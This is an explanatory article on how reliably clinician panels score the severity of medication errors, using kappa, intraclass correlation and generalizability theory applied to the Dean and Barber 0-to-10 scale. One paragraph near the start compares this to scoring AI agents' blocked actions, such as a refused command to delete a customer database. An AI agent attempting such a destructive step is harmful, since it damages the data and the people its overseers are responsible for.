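# Reliability of multi-judge panels scoring the severity of medication errors

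## What a severity panel does and how its agreement is measured

A medication error is a failure in prescribing, preparing or giving a drug that harms a patient or could have done so. Hospitals count these errors, but a count gives the same weight to a late vitamin tablet and a fatal overdose, so researchers often also ask a severity panel to judge how serious each error was. The panel consists of several clinicians, usually pharmacists, physicians and nurses, who each read a short description of every error and score the harm.

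Between June 2006 and May 2007, the pharmacy of a French teaching hospital received 6,607 chemotherapy prescriptions. One of them ordered 1,830 mg of cisplatin, a highly toxic cancer drug, instead of 183 mg. Staff caught the mistake before anyone gave the dose. In *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, Ranchon, Salles and colleagues (2011) assessed the value of catching such errors by asking physicians how much harm each one would have done to the patient if nobody had noticed it.

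Two physicians from the relevant specialty independently judged the potential severity of each of 138 faulty prescriptions, using the chart, the patient's history and the drug's known pharmacology. Pharmacists assessed another 191 that looked harmless. The published estimate is that interception prevented "four to eight deaths". This range matches the totals of the physicians' lower and higher counts in each specialty, which were three and three potential deaths in haematology, one and three in oncology, and zero and two in lung medicine.

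### Potential and actual harm

Potential harm is the harm clinicians would expect an error to cause if it reached a patient, whether or not it did. Actual harm is the harm a patient is known to have suffered. The cisplatin order caused no actual harm and no longer can, so judges can only score its potential harm. In *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, a study from a Chinese women and children's hospital, pharmacists had stopped every error, and two investigators graded each one on the explicit assumption that it had reached the patient.

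Even when an error is not intercepted, a panel may have to judge its severity instead of relying on observed harm, because nobody followed up the patient, the notes are too thin to separate the drug's effect from the illness, or the patient was lucky. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication overdose*, a case commentary from an American patient-safety agency, describes a patient whose blood level of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, rose too high. The patient showed no sign of poisoning because a pharmacist queried the ambiguous order after a single dose. There was no actual harm, but a panel scoring potential harm might reasonably have placed the overdose high on the scale. A study that reports "severity" is therefore hard to use unless it says whether it means actual or potential harm.

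The University of Bath's *Scoring medication errors using a new system* is a survey form that describes 50 error cases in a sentence or two each. In one, a patient missed a single 2.5 mg dose of the blood-pressure drug enalapril. In another, a patient was injected over one minute with 3.5 g of esmolol, a drug that slows the heart, instead of the prescribed 35 mg. Judges score each case from 0 (no effect) to 10 (death). Dean and Barber designed this scale in *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors* (1999) so that judges could use it without knowing patient outcomes. Judges get no full clinical history and are instructed to think of "a typical patient". Each judge has to imagine that patient, which is one reason their scores may differ.

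A similar problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out a task through a series of their own steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A blocked action is a step that a safeguard stopped before it had any effect, such as a command to delete a customer database that a permission rule refused. As with the cisplatin order, there is no outcome to inspect, so someone has to read a record and judge how much damage would have followed. How useful that judgement is depends partly on whether another judge would have reached the same one.

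### Percentage agreement and kappa

The table below is invented, and so is every coefficient calculated from it. Three judges score five error cases from 0 to 10.

| Error case | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Iron tablet taken with an antibiotic that it partly blocks | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2. One missed blood-pressure tablet | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3. First day of an antibiotic for a chest infection missed | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4.0 |
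| 4. Two blood thinners together for two days | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 5. Ten times the prescribed dose of insulin | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Judge's mean | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.7 |

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. Here it is zero both for A and B and for A and C, which mostly shows that exact matches are too much to expect on an eleven-point scale. The measure is more useful when scores are grouped into categories. Suppose a hospital treats any case scored 5 or above as clinically significant. *The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence* used the same cutoff, applied to the mean score of four judges. With this cutoff, A and C agree on all five cases, while A and B agree on four (80%) and disagree on the missed antibiotic.

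Some of that 80% would turn up even if the judges were guessing. Kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. Judge A puts two cases in five above the line and Judge B three in five. If they dealt out those verdicts at random, both would land above the line 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time and both below it 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. So $p_e$ is 0.48, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. A and C reach 1, which is perfect.

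In the French chemotherapy study, Ranchon and colleagues found a kappa of 0.75 between the two haematologists, 0.51 in oncology and 0.42 in lung medicine. The disagreement also affected the estimates of avoided costs. For the same 37 prescriptions, the estimate was €16,190 based on one lung physician's answers and €9,240 based on the other's.

Kappa is hard to compare across studies partly because it depends on how small disagreements are treated. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) works through 33 recordings of fetal heart rate that experts had classed as normal, suspicious or pathological. Two of the experts agreed on 69.7% of the recordings and were never more than one category apart. Plain kappa for their ratings is 0.55. Giving partial credit for ratings one category apart raises kappa for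 the same ratings to 0.66 or 0.77, depending on how steeply the penalty grows with the distance between categories.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. In another invented example, two judges sort 100 cases and each flags ten as harmful, but only two of those are the same cases. They agree on 84 cases, the two that both flag and the 82 that neither flags. Because chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is only 0.11. If each judge had flagged 50 cases and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

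### The intraclass correlation

Agreement and reliability are different properties, though many papers use the words interchangeably. Agreement, as Vanbelle and colleagues define it, is how close the judges' scores for the same case lie. Reliability is how well the scores tell one case from another in spite of the judges' errors. The usual reliability coefficient for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, write the version for a single judge as a share of variance:

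$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{case}}{\sigma^2_{case} + \sigma^2_{judge} + \sigma^2_{residual}}$$

The first term is the real variance between cases. The second is the variance between the judges' average scores. The third is the remaining variance, which comes from judges' differing views of particular cases and from inconsistency. For the invented table, these components are 7.33, 0.80 and 2.67, which gives 7.33 / 10.80, or 0.68, so about two thirds of the variance in one judge's scores reflects differences between the cases.

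The ICC adds a way to separate two kinds of disagreement, both of which appear in the table. Judge B scores every case exactly two points above Judge A. This is a difference in judge severity, a steady tendency to score high or low. The two judges rank the cases identically, so subtracting two points from each of B's scores would make them match A's. Judge C has the same average as A but ranks the cases differently, so no fixed adjustment would make their scores match. C scores the blocked antibiotic as more serious than the missed one, and the blood thinners as more serious than the insulin.

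The consistency form of the ICC ignores judge severity by dropping $\sigma^2_{judge}$ from the formula, while the agreement form keeps it and counts severity as error. Both are reliability coefficients, despite the second one's name. For A and B, the consistency form gives 1.00 and the agreement form 0.83. For A and C, the consistency form gives 0.60. Kappa at the cut-off of 5 put the pairs in the opposite order, with 1.00 for A and C and 0.62 for A and B.

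Both orderings are correct because they suit different uses of the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper, uses attractiveness ratings to show that it is acceptable for some judges to score consistently higher than others when only the highest- and lowest-rated faces are wanted, but not when faces are selected above a fixed score. Similarly, a hospital can accept such differences when choosing its ten worst errors for investigation, but if it reports every error above 5, a harsh judge changes the count.

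The effect of a harsh judge also depends on whether the same judges score every case. If they do, and the hospital averages their scores, a harsh judge raises all the means equally and the ranking stays the same. If different judges score different cases, an error may look serious only because a harsh judge scored it. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) defended the consistency form on the grounds that a constant difference between judges leaves the ranking intact, against a colleague's view that it was never a proper measure of judges' reliability. In their worked example, four judges scored six targets, and the coefficient for a single judge was 0.29 when differences in harshness counted as error and 0.71 when they did not.

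The calculation of the 0.71 also treats those four judges as the only ones of interest. Ten Hove and colleagues think this is rarely if ever justified, and for a severity panel they are surely right, because a hospital wants to know how well the scores would hold up with other pharmacists or nurses as judges. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to name the one they used. Without that, readers can't tell what kind of agreement "ICC = 0.7" measures.

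### One judge or the mean of several

All the ICCs so far describe one judge working alone. Most panels use the mean of several judges' scores, and a mean is steadier because individual errors partly cancel. For a mean of $k$ judges the formula divides the error by $k$:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{case}}{\sigma^2_{case} + (\sigma^2_{judge} + \sigma^2_{residual})/k}$$

In the invented table, the ICC rises from 0.68 for one judge to 0.86 for the mean of three. It also rises with real scores. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four judges scored the quality of clinical guidelines for a blood vessel disease, and the average ICC was 0.73 for one judge and 0.91 for the mean of four.

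The single-judge ICC and the panel ICC describe the same judges scoring the same errors, so it is a mistake to compare one study's single-judge figure with another's panel figure. This mistake is easy to make when abstracts print only "ICC". An ICC of 0.80 for the mean of four judges implies, by calculation, an ICC of 0.50 for each judge alone. Those judges are less reliable than the judges in a study that reports a single-judge ICC of 0.60, although their panel figure is higher. The right figure to quote depends on how the scores will be used. If one pharmacist will score next year's errors, the single-judge figure is the relevant one. Generalizability theory, which builds on the same division of variance as the ICC, addresses how many judges a panel needs.

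### When the cases are all alike

The spread between cases is in the numerator of every ICC, so the coefficient depends on the cases as much as on the judges. Removing the blood thinner and insulin cases from the invented table, with the scores for the three milder cases unchanged, lowers the ICC from 0.68 to zero. Three cases are far too few for a serious estimate, and part of the drop occurs because C's disagreements are concentrated in those cases. But less variation between cases lowers the ICC even when the judges' error stays the same. If that error remains 3.47 and the case variance shrinks from 7.33 to 1, the single-judge ICC falls to 0.22, although the judges are no worse than before.

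Vanbelle and colleagues treat reliability as a property of a population of cases, and note that weighted kappa can be near zero even when weighted agreement is as high as 0.85. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a protocol for scoring the policies of scientific journals, calls this combination of low reliability and high agreement rare. It may be less rare for medication errors. Ranchon and colleagues estimated that 81.4% of the faulty prescriptions their hospital intercepted would have had no impact, so a panel scoring an ordinary month of such errors would see many similar cases. Judges can tell cases apart much more easily in a test set that runs from a missed tablet to a hundredfold overdose, so the ICC from that set will overstate their reliability on an ordinary month of errors.

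None of these coefficients measures validity, which is whether the scores are right. Judges who share a false belief about a drug will agree and all be wrong. Testing validity requires outside evidence, so in *Validity and reliability of a method to estimate the potential harm of medication errors*, Al Atassi, Chan and colleagues (2024) included 15 errors with known outcomes among the 50 that their judges scored. Mean scores rose with the actual harm and did not overlap between outcome categories.

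## How generalizability theory sets the number of judges

The mean of several judges' scores is more reliable than one judge's score, but each extra judge must score every case. Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out how many judges are enough. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and colleagues began developing it at the University of Illinois and set it out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Robert Brennan later wrote its standard textbook. Dean and Barber brought the method to medication errors in 1999.

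In the first stage, a generalizability study, researchers collect scores and estimate how much of their spread comes from each source. In the second, a decision study, they use those estimates to predict how reliable other panels would be. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam saw the estimates as a means of "designing an efficient procedure for a particular decision purpose".

Most textbooks explain generalizability theory with students sitting an exam, where the student is being measured and the examiner is a source of measurement error. On a severity panel, the medication error case is being measured instead of a student. Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, make the same switch for patients who rate the seriousness of health states described in writing. If the aim is a number for each health state, the description is being measured and the patient is the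 judge.

### Splitting the variance

In the simplest design every judge scores every case. Suppose five judges each score the same 50 error cases from 0 to 10. This example is invented, and so is every figure calculated from it below. Each of the 250 scores is the sum of four parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall mean} + \text{case effect} + \text{judge effect} + \text{remainder}$$

The case effect is how far the case lies above or below the average case. The judge effect is judge severity. The remainder is what is left of a score after subtracting the other three parts, and its variance in the example is 3.2.

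The variance between cases takes one more step. The 50 case means have a variance of 4.64, but some of that is error, because each mean still contains a fifth of the remainder variance. The same goes for the five judges' averages, which have a variance of 0.864 and each contain a fiftieth of it. Removing the error gives the two variance components:

$$\sigma^2_{case} = 4.64 - \frac{3.2}{5} = 4.0 \qquad\qquad \sigma^2_{judge} = 0.864 - \frac{3.2}{50} = 0.8$$

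*An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a teaching module from the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gets the same estimates from an analysis of variance. When the sample is small, a variance component estimate can come out negative by chance. Since a true variance cannot be negative, researchers often set such an estimate to zero before continuing.

The three components add up to 8.0, the variance of a single score. Real differences between cases account for half of it, differences in judge severity for a tenth, and the residual for two fifths. The corresponding standard deviations are 2.0, 0.9 and 1.8 points.

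The remainder still combines judges' differing views of particular cases with inconsistency, such as when a judge scores the last ten cases in a hurry. Bloch and Norman point out that the two can't be separated when each judge scores each case only once.

### Predicting the reliability of other panels

A decision study treats a panel's mean score for a case as an estimate of the case's universe score, which is the mean it would receive if every judge in the population scored it. The universe score is free of any one judge's error. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) predicts the error of a new panel by dividing each variance component that involves judges by the number of judges, $n$. The case variance stays the same because adding judges doesn't change how much the cases differ.

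Two coefficients follow. The relative one, usually called the generalizability coefficient, counts only the remainder as error:

$$\text{relative} = \frac{\sigma^2_{case}}{\sigma^2_{case} + \sigma^2_{remainder}/n}$$

The absolute one, which the textbooks call the index of dependability or phi, also counts judge severity:

$$\text{absolute} = \frac{\sigma^2_{case}}{\sigma^2_{case} + \sigma^2_{judge}/n + \sigma^2_{remainder}/n}$$

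These coefficients are the consistency and agreement forms of the ICC, written for a panel of any size. The square root of the absolute error variance is the standard error of a case's score, which has the advantage of being in points on the scale.

| Judges | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
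| 3 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

As with the two forms of the ICC, a hospital that only ranks last month's errors needs the relative coefficient, and one that investigates every error scoring above 5 needs the absolute coefficient. In the example, the relative coefficient almost reaches 0.8 with three judges, while the absolute coefficient takes four judges to reach it.

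The relative coefficient is enough for ranking only if every judge scores every case. If the hospital gives each case to whichever four judges are free, differences in judge severity also affect the ranking. Relative error becomes as large as absolute error, and the coefficient for ranking falls from 0.83 to 0.80. Scores collected this way are also a poor basis for a generalizability study, because analysts can't separate judge severity from the remainder. The NCME module describes a fully crossed design as generally preferable for this first stage, even when the panel will later work differently.

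For a cut-off, the standard error is often more informative than either coefficient. If errors follow a normal distribution, the mean of four judges in the example lies within one point of the universe score about 68% of the time and within two points about 95% of the time. With a cut-off of 5, a hospital that wanted to be about 95% sure which side a case was on could trust only panel means above 7 or below 3. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, does the same calculation for a Californian science test that examiners scored from 0 to 4. With eight tasks, one examiner and a pass mark of 2, a score of 2.6 or more was a safe pass and 1.4 or less was a safe fail.

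With four judges, judge severity accounts for 0.2 of the total error variance of 1.0. It shifts all of a panel's scores in the same direction, so it does not average out across cases. An average or count over many cases therefore needs a separate calculation.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

Many papers report a single reliability figure and no variance components. That is still enough to predict other panel sizes, using a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Bloch and Norman describe it as dividing the error variance by $k$, here the number of judges, and it takes two lines to derive. Set the variance of one judge's scores to 1. The single-judge reliability $r_1$ is then the case variance, and $1 - r_1$ is the error. Averaging $k$ judges divides the error by $k$:

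$$r_k = \frac{r_1}{r_1 + (1-r_1)/k} = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

In the invented example, $r_1$ is 0.56 for ranking, and the formula gives 0.83 for four judges, as before. Using the absolute coefficient of 0.50 instead gives 0.80. The formula produces the same type of coefficient, ranking or absolute, as the one entered.

Solving the equation for $r_1$ recovers single-judge reliability from a panel's:

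$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

This inverse lets a reader compare panels of different sizes. A coefficient of 0.90 implies a single-judge reliability of 0.75 if it is for the mean of three judges, but only 0.47 if it is for the mean of ten.

Solving for $k$ instead gives the number of judges needed for a target reliability $R$:

$$k = \frac{R}{1-R} \times \frac{1-r_1}{r_1}$$

The next table applies this to four values of single-judge reliability and rounds up to whole judges.

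| Single-judge reliability | Judges for 0.7 | Judges for 0.8 | Judges for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The benefit of adding judges shrinks quickly. With a single-judge reliability of 0.5, the second judge adds 0.17 to the coefficient, the third 0.08, the fourth 0.05 and the tenth less than 0.01. Raising the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 2.25 times as many judges, apart from rounding, regardless of single-judge reliability. Single-judge reliability affects panel size at least as much as the target coefficient does. If clearer case descriptions raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, a panel aiming for a coefficient of 0.8 could use three judges instead of six.

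The number of judges needed in one field does not carry over to another. In the Californian science test, three examiners scored each student on five tasks, and Brennan reports that the variance components involving examiners were close to zero, apart from a residual that also contains every unexplained source of error. The test needed no more than two examiners, and one might have been enough, probably because they were well trained and had detailed scoring rules. In studies from 1912 and 1913, teachers without such rules gave widely varying grades to the same essays and geometry answers. A severity panel that imagines what an error would have done to a typical patient is probably more like those teachers than like the science examiners, but only a generalizability study can show how similar it is.

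### Judges from different professions

Generalizability theory treats judges as one of several sources of error, each called a facet. In *Moving beyond Cronbach's Alpha and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a primer for pharmacy teachers, Peeters (2021) recommends the theory for assessments where several facets act at once. For a severity panel, the obvious second facet is the judges' profession.

In generalizability theory, judges are nested within professions when each judge belongs to only one profession, as here. The variance now has five components: differences between cases, differences between professions in average harshness, differences in harshness between judges of the same profession, the interaction between cases and professions, and a remainder. The interaction is present if, say, pharmacists as a group take drug interactions more seriously than nurses do.

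To see what this changes, suppose the example's judge variance of 0.8 consists of 0.3 between professions and 0.5 between judges within them, and that its remainder of 3.2 consists of 0.8 for the interaction and 2.4 for everything else. With $p$ professions and $m$ judges from each, the error for ranking cases is

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{0.8}{p} + \frac{2.4}{p \times m}$$

A panel of four pharmacists has an error of 1.4 and a coefficient of 0.74. Two pharmacists and two nurses reach 0.80, and one judge from each of four professions reaches 0.83. Adding pharmacists to an all-pharmacist panel reduces only the second term. Even with a thousand pharmacists, the coefficient would stay just under 0.83, because they would all share their profession's view of each case. The Spearman-Brown formula does not account for this limit, because it divides all the error by the number of judges.

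The calculation treats the professions on the panel as a sample from a larger set. A hospital could instead decide to always use one pharmacist, one physician and one nurse, and to measure the average view of only those three professions. Profession is then a fixed facet, and the interaction counts as part of the universe score rather than as error. For the same three judges, the coefficient rises from 0.79 to 0.84. In the NCME module's example, where two examiners mark essay questions, fixing the questions raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. Neither increase means the scores are better, because the higher coefficient applies only to those particular professions or questions.

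Brennan thinks that treating examiners and tasks as samples is almost always preferable. Professions seem to me a reasonable exception... 

because a hospital has only a handful of relevant ones to choose from and can include them all.

A study that uses judges from a single profession cannot estimate the interaction. Brennan calls this "the problem of one", and the NCME module warns that it biases the results. In the example, a study with only pharmacists would count the interaction as real variance between cases. It would report a case variance of 4.8 and a remainder of 2.4, and predict a reliability of 0.89 for a panel of four. That figure is correct for four other pharmacists but too high for clinicians in general, for whom the correct figure is 0.74.

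### Scoring on more than one occasion

Asking judges to score the same cases again some weeks later adds occasion as a facet. Bloch and Norman describe such a design for radiology, in which three readers examine 50 chest films twice, two weeks apart. The second round lets analysts split the residual variance into stable disagreement between judges and inconsistency within each judge.

The split helps in deciding whether to add a second judge or have the first judge score every case again. Suppose 2.0 of the remainder in the example is stable disagreement and 1.2 is inconsistency. If one judge scores every case twice, only the inconsistency shrinks, and the relative coefficient rises from 0.56 to 0.61. If a second judge scores every case once, both parts shrink and the coefficient rises to 0.71. When the two judges are equally reliable, adding the second is always at least as good as having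 the first score again.

All the judges' scores may also shift together. If a fatal insulin overdose has been in the news, the whole panel may score insulin errors higher that week, and in a study with a single session this would look like a real difference between cases. Few studies include a second occasion, because it is costly and difficult to arrange. Brennan nevertheless recommends at least small studies that do, and expects scores to vary somewhat between occasions.

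### What the predictions assume

The formulas treat a study's judges as a random sample from a population that the researcher must define. In Brennan's example, one investigator wants college instructors with a doctorate in English to mark essays, and another wants high school teachers. Both choices are acceptable, but the first investigator's results may be of little use to the second. Researchers who recruit severity judges from among interested colleagues have not drawn a random sample, so it is safest to assume that their results apply only to similar judges.

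Adding a judge who is much less consistent than the others can make a panel less reliable. Suppose a judge with a remainder variance of 12.8 joins one with the example's remainder variance of 3.2. The error variance of their mean is (3.2 + 12.8) / 4, or 4.0, compared with 3.2 for the first judge alone. The relative coefficient falls from 0.56 to 0.50, whereas the Spearman-Brown formula would have predicted a rise to 0.71.

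Averaging also depends on the judges scoring independently, because only independent errors cancel. If judges talk before scoring, or all work from the same misleading summary, they share part of their error. Like the error from a shared profession, this error doesn't shrink as the panel grows. It looks like real variance between cases in the analysis, so the coefficient rises without the scores becoming more accurate. Brennan warns of a related problem with the common practice of getting a third rating when two examiners differ by more than one point. The final two ratings then usually differ by at most a point, so the procedure almost guarantees a small standard error. The practice helps only if the scores still mean the same thing, which they may not if the first two examiners influence the third.

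Variance components estimated from a small study are imprecise. With 50 cases and five judges, a rough 95% interval for the relative coefficient of a four-judge panel runs from 0.75 to 0.90. The variance in judge severity is far less certain, because five judges provide only five averages to compare. If the effects are normally distributed, the estimate of 0.8 is compatible with a true value between about 0.25 and 7. The absolute coefficient for four judges would be 0.82 at the low end of that range and 0.61 at the high end. Adding cases would hardly narrow the range, so a study meant to support decisions about a cut-off needs more judges than the panel it is used to design.

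A single standard error is an average over cases, and judges may agree closely about a missed vitamin tablet but hardly at all about a drug interaction. For the mean of two scores, Brennan gives the standard error for one case as half the difference between them. The estimated error is therefore zero if both judges score a case 5, but three points if they score it 2 and 8, although the mean is the same. An estimate from two scores is very crude, but the variation between cases is a good reason to report the spread of scores for each case along with the mean.

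### Where the target of 0.8 comes from

The target of 0.8 for a panel is a convention rather than a requirement of the theory, and recommended values vary with how the scores will be used. Bloch and Norman call for "well over 0.8" for high-stakes exams and consider 0.6 to 0.7 typical when the results only serve as feedback. Peeters gives 0.80 as an example of an acceptable threshold.

Researchers often cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally for a minimum reliability of 0.70. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, found no universal standard in the book. Nunnally accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, to save time and energy, and 0.80 for basic research that compares groups or looks for correlations. Where important decisions depend on an individual score, Nunnally's minimum was 0.90 and the desirable level 0.95.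 Lance and colleagues found 40 articles that cited the book for the 0.70 figure, but only four were about early research or developing a new scale.

By Nunnally's standard, a coefficient of 0.80 is adequate for a study comparing the average severity of errors on two wards, but too low for deciding what to do about one particular error. In the invented example, reaching an absolute coefficient of 0.90 would take nine judges, more than twice as many as reaching 0.80 would.

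Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, call it misguided to treat a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 as proof that a test measures individuals precisely, because reliability describes a group and assessing the precision of an individual's score requires the standard error. Brennan likewise notes that an investigator might reasonably accept a fairly low coefficient as long as the individual scores are accurate.

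The next table shows how much difference this makes. The invented judges' error stays the same, and only the variance between the cases changes.

| Variance between cases | Judges needed for an absolute coefficient of 0.8 | Standard error with that panel (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 4.0 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 9.0 | 2 | 1.4 |

A hospital that tested its panel on a very varied set of cases would conclude that two judges were enough, which would leave it with a standard error of 1.4 points. If it used a more uniform set, it would conclude that it needed sixteen. This difference is appropriate for ranking, because similar cases are harder to put in order and need more precise scores. It makes little sense for a fixed cut-off, because whether a panel puts a case on the right side of the line depends on the standard error and the case's distance from the line, not on how varied the other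 cases are.

When scores are compared with a cut-off, it is better to choose a tolerable standard error first and calculate the number of judges from it. In the example, that number is 4.0 divided by the square of the standard error, so halving the error takes four times as many judges. With four judges, a case whose universe score is 8 would almost never be scored below a cut-off of 5, while a case at 5.5 would be about 31% of the time. Sixteen judges would reduce that to 16%. Because a large panel mostly helps with cases near the cut-off, a hospital could have four judges score everything and add more only for those cases.

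## The 0-to-10 severity scale in the UK, Germany and Brazil

Researchers who want a panel's mean score for potential harm often use the 0-to-10 scale that Dean and Barber published in 1999. Teams in Germany, Brazil and Bath have since repeated the original test, so there are four estimates of how many judges the scale needs.

### The British study

Dean and Barber gave 50 error cases to 30 health professionals from four UK hospitals. The judges scored ten of the cases twice, so a full set would be 1,800 scores. Sixteen of the cases came from published reports that gave the patient's actual outcome.

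The two researchers considered four sources of variance (the case, the judge, the judge's profession and the occasion of scoring) and their interactions. Only the ten repeated cases could show variation between occasions, so a single model with all four sources would have had to rely on those ten. They instead used one model for the ten repeated cases, leaving out profession, and another for all 50 cases, leaving out occasion.

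Differences between cases accounted for most of the variance in scores. At least four judges had to score each case once to get a generalizability coefficient above 0.8, the level the researchers had chosen as acceptable. Neither the judges' professions nor the number of scoring occasions affected reliability. The lack of effect from repeated scoring suggests that individual judges scored cases consistently and that most of the disagreement was between judges.

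The finding about four judges implies that the reliability of one British judge was between roughly 0.50 and 0.57. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four judges would fall short of 0.8 if single-judge reliability were below 0.50, and three would be enough if it were above about 0.57. This range is derived from the published conclusion and assumes that the judges were interchangeable.

Basil, Tahir and colleagues (2024) give a more exact figure in *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, a study of errors in Malaysian intensive care units for newborns. In describing the scale, they report a coefficient of 0.859 for five judges, apparently from the 1999 study. That would mean 0.55 for one judge, 0.79 for three and 0.83 for four, so three British judges would have fallen just short of the target.

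Fifty cases are also too few to determine exactly how many judges are needed. If 30 judges score 50 cases and the estimated reliability of one judge is 0.55, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.66, assuming that the cases are a random sample and the effects are normally distributed. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 could then take three to five judges. With ten cases, the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.81 and the number of judges from one to eight, so the model that included occasions supports only loose conclusions.

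### The repeats in Germany, Brazil and Bath

Taxis, Dean and Barber published a German validation of the scale in 2002. They had usable scores from 27 judges for 49 cases. A panel with one judge from each profession reached a coefficient of 0.86. The German judges gave significantly lower scores than the British judges. This difference matters more for cut-offs than for reliability.

The German result is usually read as a recommendation to use three judges. But given a coefficient of 0.86 for three judges, the simple formula predicts 0.67 for one and 0.80 for two, so two judges would seem to be enough. This is uncertain because the 0.86 could be rounded up from 0.855, which would give just under 0.80 for two. A panel of two could also do worse than the formula predicts, because the formula ignores differences between professions and two judges can't represent all three.

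For *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors*, Franklin, Assunção-Costa and colleagues (2023) invited 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in Brazil to score the 50 cases used in the British study. As in that study, ten of the cases appeared twice. The team concluded that reaching a coefficient of 0.8 required at least three judges.

A different mix of errors cannot explain why Brazil needed three judges and Britain four, because the cases were the same. The difference in reliability may still be tiny, because a single-judge reliability of 0.56 leads to a recommendation of four judges and 0.58 leads to three.

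Franklin and colleagues checked the repeated scores with a Bland-Altman analysis, which plots the difference between two measurements against their average. For all three professions, the differences were spread evenly above and below the mean difference. This is mildly reassuring, because differences can be evenly spread and still vary widely.

Al Atassi and colleagues tested the old scale alongside a new one in Bath. Their 30 judges scored 50 errors on both scales and re-scored ten of them two weeks later. On the old scale, a judge could reasonably give a 5 both to an error that will certainly cause moderate harm and to one that will probably do nothing but might kill. To address this ambiguity, judges using the new scale estimate the probability of each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers convert the five percentages into a score from 0 to 10.

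The University of Bath survey form includes two examples of how judges could divide 100% among five levels of harm. For paracetamol tablets dispensed a week after their expiry date, a judge might put 99% on negligible harm and 1% on minor harm. For a failure to respond to very high levels of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing, a judge could put 25% on minor, 50% on moderate, 24.5% on major and 0.5% on catastrophic harm. If the five levels were worth 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points (weights invented here for illustration), the gentamicin error would score 5.0 and the paracetamol error about 0.03.

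The extra work did not improve reliability. Both scales needed at least three judges to reach a reliability of 0.8. The judges found the two about equally realistic and easy to use, although 59% preferred the new one. Scores on the two scales were almost interchangeable, with one set explaining 99% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.99).

One explanation is that clinicians already allow for likelihood when they choose a number from 0 to 10. But the survey's design would also have made the two sets of scores more similar. The form asked for both scores under the same description, with the 0-to-10 score first, so a judge's first answer could easily have influenced the second. The correlation of 0.99 was also presumably calculated from mean scores over all 30 judges, and averaging that many scores removes most of the individual error that would otherwise weaken the correlation. A fairer comparison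 would give each scale to a different group of judges.

*User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration* (Jones, McGrogan and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of instructions for preparing injections, in which a smaller panel of two consultant physicians, three hospital pharmacists and two nurses scored the errors. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93, which for a panel like this equals the consistency form of the ICC for the judges' mean. The table below converts each published result into single-judge reliability. Every value in the last column is derived.

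| Study | Published result | Implied reliability of one judge |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1999 | At least four judges for more than 0.8 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Figure in Basil and colleagues | 0.859 for five judges | 0.55 |
| Germany, 2002 | 0.86 for one judge from each of three professions | 0.67 |
| Jones and colleagues, 2020 | Alpha of 0.93 for seven judges | 0.65 |
| Brazil, 2023 | At least three judges for 0.8 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
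| Bath, both scales | At least three judges for 0.8 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

The estimates are close together, which is good evidence that a panel of three or four can rank a varied set of medication errors by severity. But the estimates are not fully independent. Bryony Dean, who now publishes as Bryony Dean Franklin, is an author of the British, German and Brazilian validations and of the injection trial. The Brazilian judges also scored the British cases, so a set of errors that happened to be easy to tell apart would raise the coefficient in both the UK and Brazil.

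### Errors with known outcomes

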